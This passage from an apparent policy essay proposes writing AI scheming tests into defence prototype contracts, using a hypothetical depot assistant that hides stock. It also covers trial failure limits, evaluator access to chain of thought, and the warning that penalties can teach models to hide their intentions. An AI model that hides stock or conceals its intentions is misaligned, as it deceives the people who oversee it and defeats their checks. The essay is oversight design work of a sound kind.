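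CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what makes a company a supply chain risk. If a model's unpredictability were enough to make its supplier a risk, the department could exclude almost any supplier of language models. Yet the ruling does not require the department to test the models it keeps.

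### Writing test results into prototype contracts

The department can make scheming tests binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract, without waiting for new rules. It often buys new technology through prototype agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, was a prototype agreement. By law, a company that wins such an agreement in competition and successfully completes the prototype can receive a follow-on production contract without competing again.

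The agreement can specify what counts as success. For the depot assistant, it might require that:

- the assistant hides stock at most once in 3,000 unprovoked trials;
- evaluators can read its raw chain of thought and internal activity;
- the supplier delivers the same version that testers examined, and submits each new version for fresh tests;
- the supplier reports any similar behaviour that it finds in its own tests.

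If the assistant failed once in 3,000 trials and could not recognise them as trials, its failure rate would be below about 0.16%, with 95% confidence. A supplier that failed to meet the limit could lose its easy route to production, which may be worth far more than the prototype. The limit would be set before anyone saw the results, as in a test master plan.

Programme officials could still get round the limit on scheming, because the department's guidance allows them to treat a prototype as successful if it produces an unexpectedly favourable result, even if it missed some of its goals. An official under pressure to field the assistant could cite the staff time it had saved and approve production. To prevent this, the agreement should say that a prototype that exceeds the limit cannot go into production, whatever else it achieves.

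Paying a supplier when its model passes a test also gives the supplier a reason to train the model for that test. The agency should therefore keep its scenarios secret and use new ones for each version of the model. CNAS warns that penalties can teach models to hide their intentions, and penalties could likewise lead suppliers to hide deception they find. The contract could give a supplier that reports deception time to find the cause, rather than being cancelled at the first sign of it, and reserve the harshest penalty for concealment.

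The developer may not be a party to the contract. The department has used Claude through other companies' platforms, and defence contractors have built it into their own products. If a contractor sold the depot an assistant based on another company's model, it could promise to report signs of scheming but might have no right to see the developer's test results. The agency would have to require the contractor to obtain the same commitments from the developer before the trials began.
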